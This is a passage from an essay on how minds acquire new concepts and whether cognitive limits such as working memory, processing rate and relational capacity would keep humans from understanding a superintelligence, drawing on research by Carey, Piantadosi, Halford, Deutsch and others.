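- At about three and a half, they come to understand all the number words they can recite. Asked for seven toys, they count out seven.

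In *One is a dot, two is a pair, three is a trend*, Das, Cheyette and colleagues describe in detail how bootstrapping could produce the last step. A child who understands "three" knows that "two" comes after "one" in the rhyme, and "three" comes after "two". The child also knows that a pair is one object more than a single thing, and a trio is one object more than a pair. These facts seem unrelated, but at some point the child notices that the two sequences match and guesses that moving to the next word always means adding one. "Five" then means one more than four, although neither of the infant systems can represent exactly five. A child who understands only "one" and "two" has just one match to go on, which may be why children do not make this guess at that stage.

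The leap is less complete than it looks. Many children who can count out seven toys cannot say whether six or nine is more, or whether adding one to seven makes eight or nine. Das and colleagues suggest that these children answer by counting up from one each time, and often give up and guess. This fits Carey's account better than Fodor's, since an innate concept triggered by experience would presumably be fully usable from the start.

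Placeholders may also help people learn concepts that they can only understand together. Physicists relate force, mass and acceleration by *F* = *ma*, and a student who lacks all three concepts has no obvious place to begin. But the student can learn the equation as a string of symbols, use it in exercises alongside others such as *p* = *mv* for momentum, and gradually come to understand what the letters stand for. Rule and Piantadosi trace a related idea to the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who argued in 1989 that people can introduce a new mental symbol and give it content by relating it to concepts they already have. Fodor rejected theories of this kind because he did not think a concept's relations to other concepts determine what the concept is about.

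### The objection that the leap assumes its result

The psychologist Lance Rips and two colleagues objected in 2006 that bootstrapping takes for granted what it should explain. The child is supposed to conclude that each next number word means one more. But that rule also holds for quantities that run in a circle, like the hours on a clock, where one comes after twelve. Nothing that children know about sets of up to three objects distinguishes a line of numbers from a large circle. To choose correctly, they would seem to need to know already that numbers never circle back, which is a large part of having the concept of a positive integer.

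The same difficulty arises for anyone who generalises from examples, not only for children learning numbers. The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that any finite set of examples fits many rules that predict different next cases, so anyone who generalises must favour some rules over others. Another critic, the philosopher Georges Rey, also complained that Carey had not dealt with Goodman's problem, and she replied to him in Carey (2014). Children evidently do favour the line over the circle, so bootstrapping may still occur, but the objection shows that it is an incomplete explanation until someone says what makes children prefer one rule to the other.

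Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, supplied an answer by writing a program that learns to count. Their simulated learner starts with a small set of operations. It can check whether a set has one, two or three members, take a member away, find the next word in the count list, and use a procedure within itself, which programmers call recursion. Its data are sets paired with number words, with small numbers the most common, as they are in adults' speech to children. It looks for a short combination of operations that fits the data. At first, the best one handles only "one". Longer combinations that also cover "two" and "three" win out as the data accumulate, and then the learner jumps to a procedure that works for any set:

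*If the set has one member, the answer is "one". Otherwise, take a member away, count the rest by this same procedure, and move on to the next word.*

Given four apples, the procedure removes three, one at a time, to leave one. It starts at the word "one" and then moves forward three words to "four". A procedure for circular numbers would be longer, because it would need an extra instruction to return to the beginning. The learner could still acquire it, but only with evidence that the numbers repeat. This is a good answer to Rips, because a general preference for short procedures is a much weaker starting assumption than a concept of number.

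It is a poor answer to Fodor, however, because the learner could express the counting procedure from the beginning. Das and colleagues make this criticism and also raise empirical objections. In the 2012 model, the learner's initial reluctance to use recursion determines when it makes the leap. If that reluctance were slightly smaller, the learner could leap straight from "two", which real children never do. The model also implies that extra practice with one, two and three would not help a child who already knows those words, but in experiments such practice makes the leap come earlier.

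Das and colleagues built an alternative model that chooses among 75 possible systems of number meanings. Detecting the match between words and quantities makes the right system easier to reach. The model accounts for the effect of practice and for some differences between languages. For example, Slovenian has a special grammatical form for exactly two things, and children who speak it learn "two" early. Das and colleagues say their model avoids building in the concepts to be learned. But the model has a general ability to define new recursive systems, and the count list leads it to apply that ability to numbers. So Fodor could still say it had gained no expressive power.

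Rey conceded that bootstrapping may increase the concepts a mind can actually use, but maintained that it does not increase what the mind could in principle represent. Carey replied that if being able in principle to represent a concept counts as having it, everyone already has every concept they could ever come to use, which makes the claim "unproblematic, but empty". Both may be correct. Fodor was probably right that learning never extends what a mind could in principle express, but it does not follow that learning leaves people with the same thoughts they had before.

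### Building concepts out of functions

A follower of Fodor could point out that "take a member away" is already a concept, so the 2012 learner has merely exchanged one set of innate concepts for another. Piantadosi (2020), in *The computational origin of representation*, takes the argument further down, to primitives that are not recognisably concepts at all. He uses combinatory logic, a system developed in the 1920s that has only two basic functions, called K and S. K takes two inputs and returns the first:

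K *x* *y* → *x*

S takes three inputs. It gives the third to each of the other two, and then applies the first result to the second:

S *x* *y* *z* → (*x* *z*) (*y* *z*)

Neither function has anything to do with truth, but a few combinations of them behave exactly as "true", "false" and "and" should. The trick is to represent a truth value as a way of choosing between two things. Let "true" be the function that returns the first of two inputs, and "false" the function that returns the second. K already does the first job, so true = K. The combination S K does the second, as applying the rules to any *x* and *y* confirms:

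S K *x* *y* → (K *y*) (*x* *y*) → *y*

So false = S K. We can define "*p* and *q*" as *p* *q* false, which means that *p* selects either *q* or false. If *p* is true, it selects the first, *q*, and if *p* is false, it selects the second, false. The result is therefore true only when both *p* and *q* are true, which is what "and" means. Written with only the two basic functions, "and" is S S (K (K (S K))), which anyone can check by applying the rules.

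The same method works for numbers, lists and every other structure a computer can handle. If the brain's most basic operations were as powerful as S and K, it could represent all these structures without any of them being present at birth. Rule and Piantadosi conclude that humans do not need the gain in expressive power that worried Fodor, because they can already express every computable concept. The missing premise in the argument for a limit, that our initial stock of concepts is too poor, would then be false.

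This conclusion assumes that a concept is a kind of computation and that people can use their brains' basic operations to form concepts. Someone who thinks that the concept of red includes what red looks like will deny that any arrangement of S and K can express it. The second assumption could be false if one part of the brain can carry out any computation but people cannot use the results in reasoning. The visual system, for example, performs elaborate calculations that people cannot use to do arithmetic. Rule and Piantadosi reply that people learn to program in universal languages and can reason about what the programs do. This is good evidence that deliberate thought can also carry out any computation, though perhaps slowly.

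### Expressing a concept and finding it

Even if humans can express every computable concept, most of those concepts will never occur to anyone. Rule and Piantadosi compare this with typing. A word processor can express any book, but we would not say that it contains them all. They estimate that the text of *The Hobbit* carries about 587,000 bits of information (a bit being the answer to one yes-or-no question), and with an ordinary word processor, the typist must supply practically all of it. If a word processor also had an unlabelled button for each of the book's 19 chapters, the typist would only have to press the buttons in the right order. There are 19! possible orders, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁷, so selecting the right one takes log₂ 19! ≈ 57 bits. The two programs can express exactly the same texts, but producing *The Hobbit* on the ordinary one takes about 10,000 times as much information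 from the typist.

They propose the same kind of measure for how far a mind possesses a concept. If *T* is the information needed to specify the concept and *R* is the part the learner still has to get from outside, the degree of possession is *T* − *R*. Learning reduces *R*. On this measure, Fodor was wrong to separate fixing beliefs from acquiring concepts, since evidence that makes a hypothesis more probable also makes it easier to pick out from its rivals.

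Prerequisites matter because they shorten the search. Suppose that a concept corresponds to a string of 12 symbols drawn from an alphabet of ten, and that a learner can try one string per second. There are 10¹² such strings, and trying them all would take almost 32,000 years. Now suppose that each half of the string is also a useful concept. The learner can find each half by trying at most a million strings, give it a name, and treat the name as a new symbol. There are then 12 symbols, and only 12² = 144 ways to put two of them together. The whole search takes about 23 days. The learner could have expressed the full concept from the start, but would never have found it without learning the halves first.

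The search is short only if the learner can recognize a correct half when it finds one. If the first six symbols are useless without the other six, the learner cannot distinguish them from the other 999,999 candidates. A teacher who already has the concept removes this problem, because they know which intermediate steps lead to it and can present them in order, with exercises to check that the student has understood each one. In this example, the teacher could even dictate all 12 symbols, but a student who lacked the prerequisites might not know what to do with them.

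The history of zero shows how much harder a concept can be to invent than to learn. The Babylonians came to use a mark for an empty place in a written number, which let them tell 3,601 (1-0-1 in their base-60 system) from 61 (1-1), but they did not treat the mark as a number. Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) estimate in *Nothing from Something* that more than 2,400 years passed between zero's origins and the Indian mathematician Brahmagupta's definition of it as a number in AD 628. Children now learn the idea in primary school, with brains no different from the Babylonians'.

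Zeng and colleagues also tested whether small language models could discover zero. They trained models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on 10,000 additions and subtractions such as 2 − 1 + 4 + 5 = 10. None of the problems added or subtracted zero or had zero as the answer, although the digit appeared in answers like 10. The models learned these problems well but failed on ones that involved zero. With 64 examples involving zero in its training data, a model that had first learned from English text solved more than 60 per cent of the problems involving zero, and with 1,024 examples it solved more than 90 per cent. A model without the English training needed about twice as many examples to do equally well.

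The experiment separates whether a network can express a concept from whether it can find it. The same network could do arithmetic with zero only when it was given examples, so it had been able to express the concept all along but had not found it unaided. The experiment is weaker evidence about why zero is hard. The models also struggled when the researchers left out nine instead, which suggests that they have trouble with numbers at the edge of a familiar range. The English text had no mathematical symbols, but it still contained dates, times and numbers written out as words, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from language in general. Even the largest network that Zeng and colleagues tried, with a billion adjustable parameters, is far smaller than the systems that have produced new mathematical proofs, so the networks' failure is little evidence of what a stronger system could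 discover.

*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) applies the same approach to concepts of minds. It proposes that children reason about other people in something like a small programming language, which grows as they develop. A young child's version might lack any way to represent what someone else believes, and hearing adults use the word "thinks" might prompt the child to add one. So far this is a proposed model, not evidence that children learn this way. But it suggests that a person might acquire a concept for describing another mind by first hearing the word from someone who understands it, and only later using the concept in their own reasoning.

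Teaching does not always make a concept easy to learn. Rule and Piantadosi suggest that people's existing concepts can get in the way, so that *R* is larger than *T* and the learner needs more information than it takes to state the concept. They think relativity may be an example. Its equations are short, but a student who instinctively assumes time is the same for everyone will misread many of the examples meant to correct that belief. A concept that conflicted with most of people's assumptions might take a very long time to teach, even if a superintelligence could state it in one line.

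## How much a person can hold in mind, and whether more capacity makes a different kind of mind

A teacher can break a hard concept into steps, but the student still has to put the steps together, and people can hold very little in mind at once. Working memory is the store that holds information while someone is using it. A person adding 79 and 86 in their head works out that 9 + 6 = 15, then has to remember the 5 and the carried 1 while adding the tens. A mind with a much larger working memory might combine ideas that no human could combine. That would be a more concrete obstacle to understanding it than any McGinn or Fodor described.

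### Working memory

*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) describes two limits on what people can take in. The first is on judgment. Listeners identifying tones by pitch could convey only about 2.5 bits per judgment, so they made mistakes when there were more than about six pitches. The second is on immediate memory. People can repeat about seven items after hearing them once, and the number depends little on how much information each item carries. A random decimal digit carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits and a word drawn from a list of a thousand carries about 10, but people can repeat only slightly fewer words than digits. Miller concluded that immediate memory holds a limited number of chunks, units of any size that a person treats as one thing.

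Seven items now looks too high as a limit, because people rehearse and group items as they listen, which helps them recall more. In 2001 the psychologist Nelson Cowan put the limit at about four, and his later article *The Magical Mystery Four* gives a range of three to five meaningful items for young adults. In one of his experiments, people had to keep repeating the word "the" so that they could not rehearse a list. They remembered about three units, whether each unit was a single word or a pair of words they had learned to associate.

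### How many variables people can relate

Working out how four things affect one another is harder than remembering them. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, proposed measuring a task's difficulty by the number of variables a person must consider together in its hardest step. "Bigger than" relates two things, and speed, distance and time form a relation among three. A proportion such as 1/2 = 3/6 relates four numbers, which may be why children find proportions difficult. The number of steps matters much less. Counting the peas in a box takes a long time but never requires thinking about many things at once.

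Halford and three colleagues tested the limit in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), using statistical interactions. Suppose people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and this preference is stronger for carrot cakes than for chocolate cakes. Freshness and flavour then interact. If icing makes that difference in preference larger, there is a three-way interaction. Nobody can describe it one variable at a time, because the effect of each depends on the other two.

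The participants were 30 academics and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced in reading such data. They saw bar graphs of invented results and completed a verbal description to match each one. Every variable had two values, and the researchers kept the amount of material as equal as they could across problems. For example, a graph with eight bars might show either a pair of unrelated two-way interactions or one three-way interaction.

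Accuracy and speed both fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions the participants did no better than if they had guessed. Their confidence fell too. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005) quotes one of them as saying "I kept losing information". The results roughly agree with what academics said about themselves in an earlier survey. When Halford and colleagues asked 30 of them for the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence, ten said two-way, fourteen said three-way and six said four-way. (The 1998 paper counts the outcome as another variable, so by its method a three-way interaction relates four things.)

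Halford's participants could not grasp five interacting variables in a single act of thought, which is a limit on imaginative access but not on representational access. In a University of Queensland press release (2005), Halford concluded that if the world had five dimensions we would not be able to understand it. The experiment does not support so strong a claim, since people can work out the properties of a five-dimensional cube in the same way as those of a tesseract.

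### Ten bits a second

There also seems to be a limit on how fast people can take in information and act on it. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put it at about 10 bits a second, after reviewing nearly a century of measurements. Their method is to ask how many different actions a person could have chosen in a given time, ignoring variations that make no difference to the task. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is

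2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

People also take in information at roughly 10 bits a second, so slow fingers don't explain the limit. In blindfold speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one record holder studied it for around 5.5 seconds, which gives 65 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 11.8 bits a second for perception alone. A champion who memorised the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second, and another who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in about 5. Estimates for reading are 28 to 45, and for recognising objects 30 to 50, so 10 is an order-of-magnitude estimate. The senses gather about a billion bits a second, and Zheng and Meister have no explanation for why so little of this affects behaviour.

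The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told the New York Times (Zimmer, 2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. Including them would make the rate far higher, though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that the measure also excludes anything a typist does that doesn't change the text, such as pressing a key slightly harder or blinking between keystrokes.

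More importantly, the rate measures only the results of thinking, not the work behind them. A chess player who spends ten minutes choosing among 32 possible moves conveys log₂ 32 = 5 bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit a second, but may have been thinking hard throughout. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to how difficult an idea people can understand, and a much better one to how many ideas they can get through. At 10 bits a second, someone who read for 2,000 hours a year over a 40-year career would take in about 2.9 billion bits, or 360 megabytes.

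### Chunks, steps and paper

People can get round the limits of working memory by making each chunk bigger. In a 1980 study by Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon, a student increased the number of random digits he could repeat from 7 to 79 after more than 230 hours of practice. He was a keen runner and learned to hear groups of digits as running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a very fast mile. He then organised these groups into larger ones. When the researchers gave him letters instead of digits, he could repeat only about six. His working memory had not grown, but he had learned to extend it with his long-term memory. He also stayed within the limit on speed, absorbing only about 3.3 bits a second, because the researchers read out one digit a second.

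Chess players do something similar. In 1973 Chase and Herbert Simon showed a position to a master, a strong amateur and a beginner for five seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. With positions from real games, containing about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly on the first attempt, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master's advantage almost disappeared. A master recognises familiar groups of pieces, and a random position contains few of them.

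Chunks also let people build difficult concepts out of easier ones. Halford and colleagues describe how someone can treat speed as a single quantity, like the position of a needle on a dial, and then define acceleration as the change in speed divided by time. They can then treat acceleration as a single quantity and multiply it by mass to get force. The person never has to relate more than four variables at a time. But people can't reason about the parts of a chunk while they treat it as a single quantity. To see what happens to speed if the distance doubles and the time halves, they have to unpack it into distance and time again. Forming a chunk also takes repeated experience, so people have few that suit a completely unfamiliar idea.

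The other way around the limit is to work in steps. Halford and colleagues give this puzzle. If five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? Most people find it maddening. But the day before yesterday is today minus two, and five days after that is today plus three. If today plus three is Friday, then today is Tuesday and tomorrow is Wednesday. Each step is easy, but Halford and colleagues argue in *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective When Assessments Are Based on Actual Cognitive Processes*, their reply to critics, that planning the steps is hard, because a person has to see how the whole problem fits together before dividing it up. Once there is a plan, paper helps a great deal, because a person who writes down each result doesn't have to remember it.

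### Ideas with too many inseparable parts

Some ideas might have so many interdependent parts that neither chunking nor writing things down would help. To test whether a relation can be broken down, Halford and colleagues split it into relations among fewer variables, recombine these, and check whether the result matches the original.

One simple rule that fails this test completely allows only strings of four binary digits with an even number of 1s, such as 0110. Eight of the 16 possible strings obey it. Among these, all eight combinations of digits occur equally often in any three positions, so the rule cannot be detected from three digits. Reconstructing it from relations among three digits at a time would let all 16 strings back in. If the strings had 40 digits, even relations among 39 at a time would not recover the rule, because any 39 digits would look random.

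Anyone can nevertheless check a string of 40 digits. They start by saying "even" and switch between "even" and "odd" each time they come to a 1. If they finish on "even", the string obeys the rule. They only have to remember one word, because they have added a running tally to the original 40 variables. A similar method works for any rule about a finite number of yes-or-no variables, because "and", "or" and "not" are enough to write the rule, and each takes at most two values and produces one. A person with paper therefore never has to relate more than three values at a time. The number of steps may be enormous, though. A rule with no pattern may require a table with one row for every combination of values, which means about a million rows for 20 variables and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred.

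So a large number of inseparable parts creates a practical gap, sometimes a vast one. It may also prevent people from discovering a rule they could easily follow. Someone who could only compare 39 digits at a time, and who never thought of keeping a tally, might study the strings for years and conclude that they were random. Halford and colleagues think that people who cannot represent the structure of a task usually need someone else to teach them a procedure. A superintelligence that could take in all 40 digits at once could teach them one.

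The procedure would not let the learner see 40 variables bear on one another at once. That hardly matters in this example, because "an even number of 1s" is a satisfying explanation. But if the relation had no short description, a person could work through the table and get every answer right without feeling that they understood it.

### Whether capacity makes a difference in kind

The rule about even numbers of 1s also shows how a difference of degree can become a difference of kind. A mind that could hold only three digits would do no better than chance at predicting the fourth, but if it could hold one more, it might learn to predict the fourth every time.

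Cantlon and Piantadosi argued in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024) that human intelligence emerged through quantitative increases in information capacity, which is how much information a brain can store, and pass between systems such as memory, attention and learning, in a given time. Other theories attribute human intelligence to one special adaptation, such as grammar or the ability to reason about other minds. Cantlon and Piantadosi object that none of these theories easily explains the abilities the others emphasise, and that humans also outperform other primates at very basic tasks, such as remembering objects. They also offer a plausible biological mechanism, which is that the human cortex produces neurons for longer before birth than the cortex of other primates, and small genetic changes could have lengthened this period.

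In their 2008 article *Darwin's Mistake*, Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued for a sharp break between human and animal minds. They accepted that animals are good at noticing how things look and what usually follows what, but held that only humans can reason about relations apart from the particular things related. For example, someone who sees that a dog is to a doghouse as a bird is to a birdhouse is comparing two relations rather than the appearance of the animals or their homes.

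Much of the evidence comes from a matching task. An animal sees a pair of identical shapes, then chooses between another identical pair and a pair of different shapes. Since neither choice contains the original shape, only the relation "same" indicates the right answer. Apes and young children often fail. Some baboons have succeeded when each display contained many icons, but they did much worse with only a few. Penn and colleagues took this to mean that the baboons were responding to how varied the display looked and had no concept of sameness.

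Cantlon and Piantadosi describe the failures as a problem of capacity. Comparing two pairs means relating four things, and they report that apes and young children tend to succeed with relations among one, two or three things and fail with four. But chimpanzees succeed once they have learned plastic tokens or other symbols for "same" and "different", and children younger than four succeed when they have words for the relations. A natural explanation is that the symbol acts as a chunk, turning each pair into a single item and leaving only two things to compare. Crows and their relatives have also passed versions of the task involving shape, colour and size, and the density of neurons in their brains is similar to that in monkeys.

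Experiments with sequences produced a similar result. A learner who has seen { } and { [ ] } might infer a recursive rule, that each pair of brackets can enclose another, or merely that some symbols come early in a sequence and others late. Both conclusions fit the examples, but only the recursive rule would lead the learner to reject ( [ ) ]. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe a study in which Amazonian adults, American adults, American children and macaque monkeys learned sequences of symbols and then arranged new combinations. The human groups tended to nest one pair inside another. The macaques did so only after extra training, and crows later did at least as well as the macaques. Children with better working memory were more likely to nest the pairs.

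People also soon reach a limit with nested clauses. Halford and colleagues give the example "The boy the girl the man saw met slept". It is grammatical and means that the man saw the girl, the girl met the boy and the boy slept, but hardly anyone can understand it at first hearing.

The case for a break is stronger in causal reasoning. In the trap-tube task, an animal has to push food out of a tube without letting it fall into a hole. Rooks and chimpanzees that learn to do this can cope with similar tubes but fail when the new tube looks very different, as if they had learned which movements to make but not why they worked. Children of four or five quickly grasp the principle and apply it to rotated or rearranged tubes. Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that a general causal rule simply takes more information to learn than a habit does. That may be right, but they could say the same about almost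 any failure, so their theory needs independent measures of capacity that predict which tasks a species will fail.

Studies have found that people with enough practice can match the best-known chimpanzee at remembering numerals that flash briefly on a screen. Chimpanzees had seemed to outperform humans at this task, an apparent counterexample, but the earlier comparison was unfair because that chimpanzee had practised a great deal.

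On balance, the animal evidence favours Cantlon and Piantadosi's view that there is no absolute break between human and animal minds, since animals can do some of what Penn and colleagues thought only humans could. But it doesn't show that capacity alone explains how those minds differ. Humans can achieve far more than other animals, and if greater capacity was enough to produce that difference, a further increase might produce another just as large.

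### Humans, chimpanzees and superintelligence

This possibility underlies the popular analogy that a superintelligence would be to us as we are to chimpanzees. A chimpanzee cannot understand an election or a physics lecture, and we would supposedly be just as unable to understand what a superintelligence does.

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the writer Magnus Vinding rejects the analogy. He argues that people owe most of their advantage to symbolic language and to technology that each generation improves, and he describes each as a step from zero to one. Chimpanzees have no physics at all, while human physics predicts the motion of the planets very accurately. A superintelligence could improve on human physics, but it could not repeat the step from having no theories to having some. Vinding quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they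 seem to have no abstract understanding of anything. Humans already have sciences of computation, evolution and the mind that apply to minds very different from our own.

Vinding also points out that the step was largely cultural, since the first humans presumably had much the same mental potential as people today. Some archaeological evidence supports this. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* analyses sequences of marks made by hunter-gatherers in Central Europe. Statistically, the sequences could have carried about as much information as the earliest forerunner of Mesopotamian writing, which appeared roughly 35,000 years later. This is an upper limit, since nobody knows what the marks meant or how much they recorded. But it suggests that people had the mental capacity for something like writing long before writing appeared.

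The anthropologist Joseph Henrich goes further, attributing human brilliance to the sharing of information across communities and generations, according to Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023). But culture cannot be the full explanation. Cantlon and Piantadosi note that other primates do not acquire a human child's abilities even when people give them more direct teaching than a child receives. A species probably needs a certain capacity before it can accumulate culture, and culture probably accounts for most of what happens after that.

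Vinding's argument is weaker as a prediction about superintelligence. He shows that particular steps cannot happen again, but this does not rule out a different step that we have not thought of, just as no chimpanzee could have predicted language. His examples also involve very general understanding. He quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who says he could use physics to calculate the limits on a computer that surrounded a star, and game theory to describe competition inside it. Naam could do both without being able to follow any of the computer's thoughts.

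Vinding's other argument, that the range of human ability is wider than people assume, is also open to doubt. On the Elo scale, which rates chess players by their results, a beginner scores about 300 and the best human score is 2,882. Vinding cites estimates that perfect play would score about 3,600, so the best human would be closer to perfection than to a beginner. But some lists that rate chess programs against one another already include scores above 3,600. Although these scores are not directly comparable with human ratings, they make the 3,600 estimate look uncertain. Chess also has fixed rules and often ends in a draw, so it may leave less room for improvement than mathematics or engineering.

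The analogy with chimpanzees is most misleading about what the weaker mind can do to catch up. A chimpanzee with a token for "same" can solve a problem it could not solve before, but people had to invent the token and train the animal to use it. Humans invent their own symbols, write down what they cannot remember and ask for an explanation when they are lost. Chimpanzees do very little of this, and no one has found a way to teach them to do it as people do. If a superintelligence held hundreds of variables in mind where we hold four, as it might, we would be unable to think as it does, but we could still ask it to write out the steps.

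## The argument that a universal machine can follow any other mind

If a superintelligence wrote out its steps, a person could carry out every one of them. The argument from computation rests on this claim, which would hold even for a mind that explained nothing, as long as someone had its program. In full, the argument runs:

1. A superintelligence would be a finite physical system. (Assumption)
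2. A Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system as accurately as anyone likes. (Thesis)
3. So some program reproduces the superintelligence's thinking. (Follows from 1 and 2)
4. A universal machine can run any program that a Turing machine can. (Theorem)
5. A person with a rule book, a pencil and unlimited paper and time can do whatever a universal machine does. (Assumption)
6. So a person could carry out every step of the superintelligence's thinking. (Follows from 3, 4 and 5)

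This conclusion is only about carrying out steps. To show that a person could understand the superintelligence, the argument must also assume that anyone who can carry out every step of a mind's thinking can understand that mind. This assumption is easy to miss, and most of the serious objections concern it.

### The theorem, the thesis and the clerk

Turing proved the theorem in 1936. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains that a "computer" in 1936 was a person who did calculations, and that, according to the thesis, a Turing machine can do whatever such a person can do by rote. People often cite the thesis in support of the other premises, but the argument about superintelligence needs the converse, that a person can do whatever a Turing machine can. This is easier to establish, because a machine's rule table is a list of instructions that a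 person could follow. Turing wrote in 1948 that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is "in effect a universal machine".

The argument also needs the claim about physics. Philosophers call a careful version of this claim the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis, after the physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram, who each proposed something similar in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody knows whether it is true. One doubt concerns randomness, since no program could determine the next thought of a mind that relied on truly random events. But a person could still follow that mind's thinking afterwards from a record of how the events turned out. Physical processes that no Turing machine could even approximate would be a more serious exception, if any exist.

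This uncertainty matters less if the superintelligence runs on an ordinary digital computer, because its program already exists and a universal machine can run it. The engineers who built the system might have a copy of the program, but the argument includes no method for obtaining the program of an alien brain.

A superintelligence might do millions of things at once, but a clerk who does only one thing at a time can still get the same results. Suppose that two parts of a machine hold the digits 1 and 0 and swap them at the same instant, leaving 0 and 1. A clerk who changes the first digit to 0 and then copies it into the second place will get 0 and 0. But a clerk who writes both new digits on a fresh sheet before throwing away the old one will get 0 and 1, as the machine did.

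It also doesn't matter that people can hold only a little in working memory. Turing assumed from the start that a clerk can see only a limited number of symbols at once and has to look again to see more. The clerk doesn't need a long life either. Turing imagined one who does a single step at a sitting and leaves a note explaining how to carry on, so a different clerk could take over each time.

Mistakes are a greater worry. A clerk who made one mistake in every 10,000 steps would have almost no chance of completing a million steps correctly:

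(1 − 0.0001)^1,000,000 ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴

If the clerk did every step three times and accepted any answer that came up at least twice, the chance would rise to about 97 per cent, provided the mistakes were independent. Mistakes therefore make the work slower but not impossible.

### Egan's view that there is no further "up"

In *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), the science-fiction writer says that humans have already crossed a threshold that puts us on "an equal footing" with any being that has mastered abstract reasoning. He suspects that minds are like computers in this respect. His 1988 Amiga 500 could do any calculation that his 2008 iMac could, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day, though it could not always respond to outside events in time. Aliens with a billion-year head start would know a great deal that we don't, but Egan thinks that with enough patience and "a very large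 notebook" we could come to understand whatever they told us.

On this view, other minds can be faster than ours or know more, but they can't have a higher kind of intelligence. This is exactly right for computation, because making a universal machine faster does not let it compute anything new. Applying the same idea to understanding is an analogy, and Egan presents it as one.

A reader who commented on the interview pointed out that two chess programs, Chessmaster and Rybka, ran on the same hardware but differed by about 400 Elo points. On the Elo scale, a player with a 400-point advantage can expect to score

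1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−400/400)) = 10/11,

or about 91 per cent of the available points. The hardware's capacity was the same in both cases, so the difference lay in what it was running. Similarly, humans might be capable in principle of everything a superintelligence does and still be far worse at it, because we lack its methods.

The same reader suggested that the methods could be passed down. Einstein could explain his ideas to other people, and an alien only moderately cleverer than Einstein could presumably explain its ideas to him. A chain of teachers, each slightly cleverer than the last, might then connect us to a mind of any ability. But the chain works only if very little is lost along the way. If each teacher passed on 90 per cent of what they knew, only about 12 per cent would be left after 20 links.

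Other critics doubt that the highest kind of intelligence would happen to be the kind our ancestors needed to build farms and cities. They think there are more likely to be many levels, and that people started building as soon as they reached a high enough one. Egan's defenders reply that if a single threshold makes civilisation possible, the first species to cross it will find itself just above it. But this would also be true if there were another threshold further up, so the timing of human civilisation is poor evidence for either side.

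In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Stephen Wolfram asks what might lie above such a threshold. By his figures, a human brain has about 100 billion neurons, enough for language that combines words into new sentences, while a cat's 100 million or so are apparently too few. He asks what would become possible with 100 trillion, a thousand times as many as we have, and whether we could even imagine understanding it. The theory of computation does not settle this, because it classifies machines by what they can compute given unlimited time and memory. A new way of thinking could be as useful as language was without changing what a machine can compute in principle.

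### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch makes a stronger claim than Egan. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he holds that people are "universal explainers". DYEL's *Universal explainers* defines the term to mean that any human mind, given enough time and the right knowledge, can understand or create any explanation that any other human mind can. On this view, people differ in speed, memory and inclination, but not in what they could eventually explain. Deutsch also believes that humans can explain anything that can be explained. An AI that could do the same would be another universal explainer, and so no different from us in kind.

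Explaining something takes more than computing it. A program could give the correct date of every solstice for the next thousand years without explaining why there are seasons. According to *Book Review*, a summary of Deutsch's book, Deutsch counts an explanation as good if it accounts for what people observe and is hard to vary. For example, a myth that blames winter on a goddess's grief is easy to vary, because it could just as easily blame her anger. The tilt of the Earth's axis is a much better explanation, because it implies specific details, such as Australia having winter while Europe has summer.

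A universal computer also needs someone to give it a program, whereas a universal explainer has to create explanations by guessing and criticising its guesses. A laptop without a suitable program cannot explain anything. So even if people can carry out any computation, Deutsch needs a separate argument to show that they can explain everything.

Deutsch argues that if a more capable mind's advantage is only speed and memory, people can make up the difference with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. If the advantage is something else, some things can be explained but not to us, and he denies that any such things exist. His first point is good, but the second will not persuade anyone who agrees with McGinn, because it denies what McGinn asserts.

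Deutsch also appeals to other kinds of universality. According to a Fourmilab review of the book, universality has a precise definition in computing but also appears in many other places. Number systems are a simple example. Someone with only a separate symbol for each number up to 20 has no way to write 21, but ten digits and a rule about their positions are enough to write every whole number.

A system can only be universal for a particular range of things. The ten digits can express every whole number, but they can't express a half without a notation for fractions. Mathematicians later needed further notation for negative and complex numbers, and nobody knows whether the list has an end. Turing's definition specifies the range for computing, but nobody has specified the range of possible explanations, so nobody can prove that people can reach all of them.

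Deutsch could reply that people extended the number system each time they needed to, and that this ability to extend their own ideas is what makes them universal. A long record of success supports this reply, but it can't prove that we could manage every extension.

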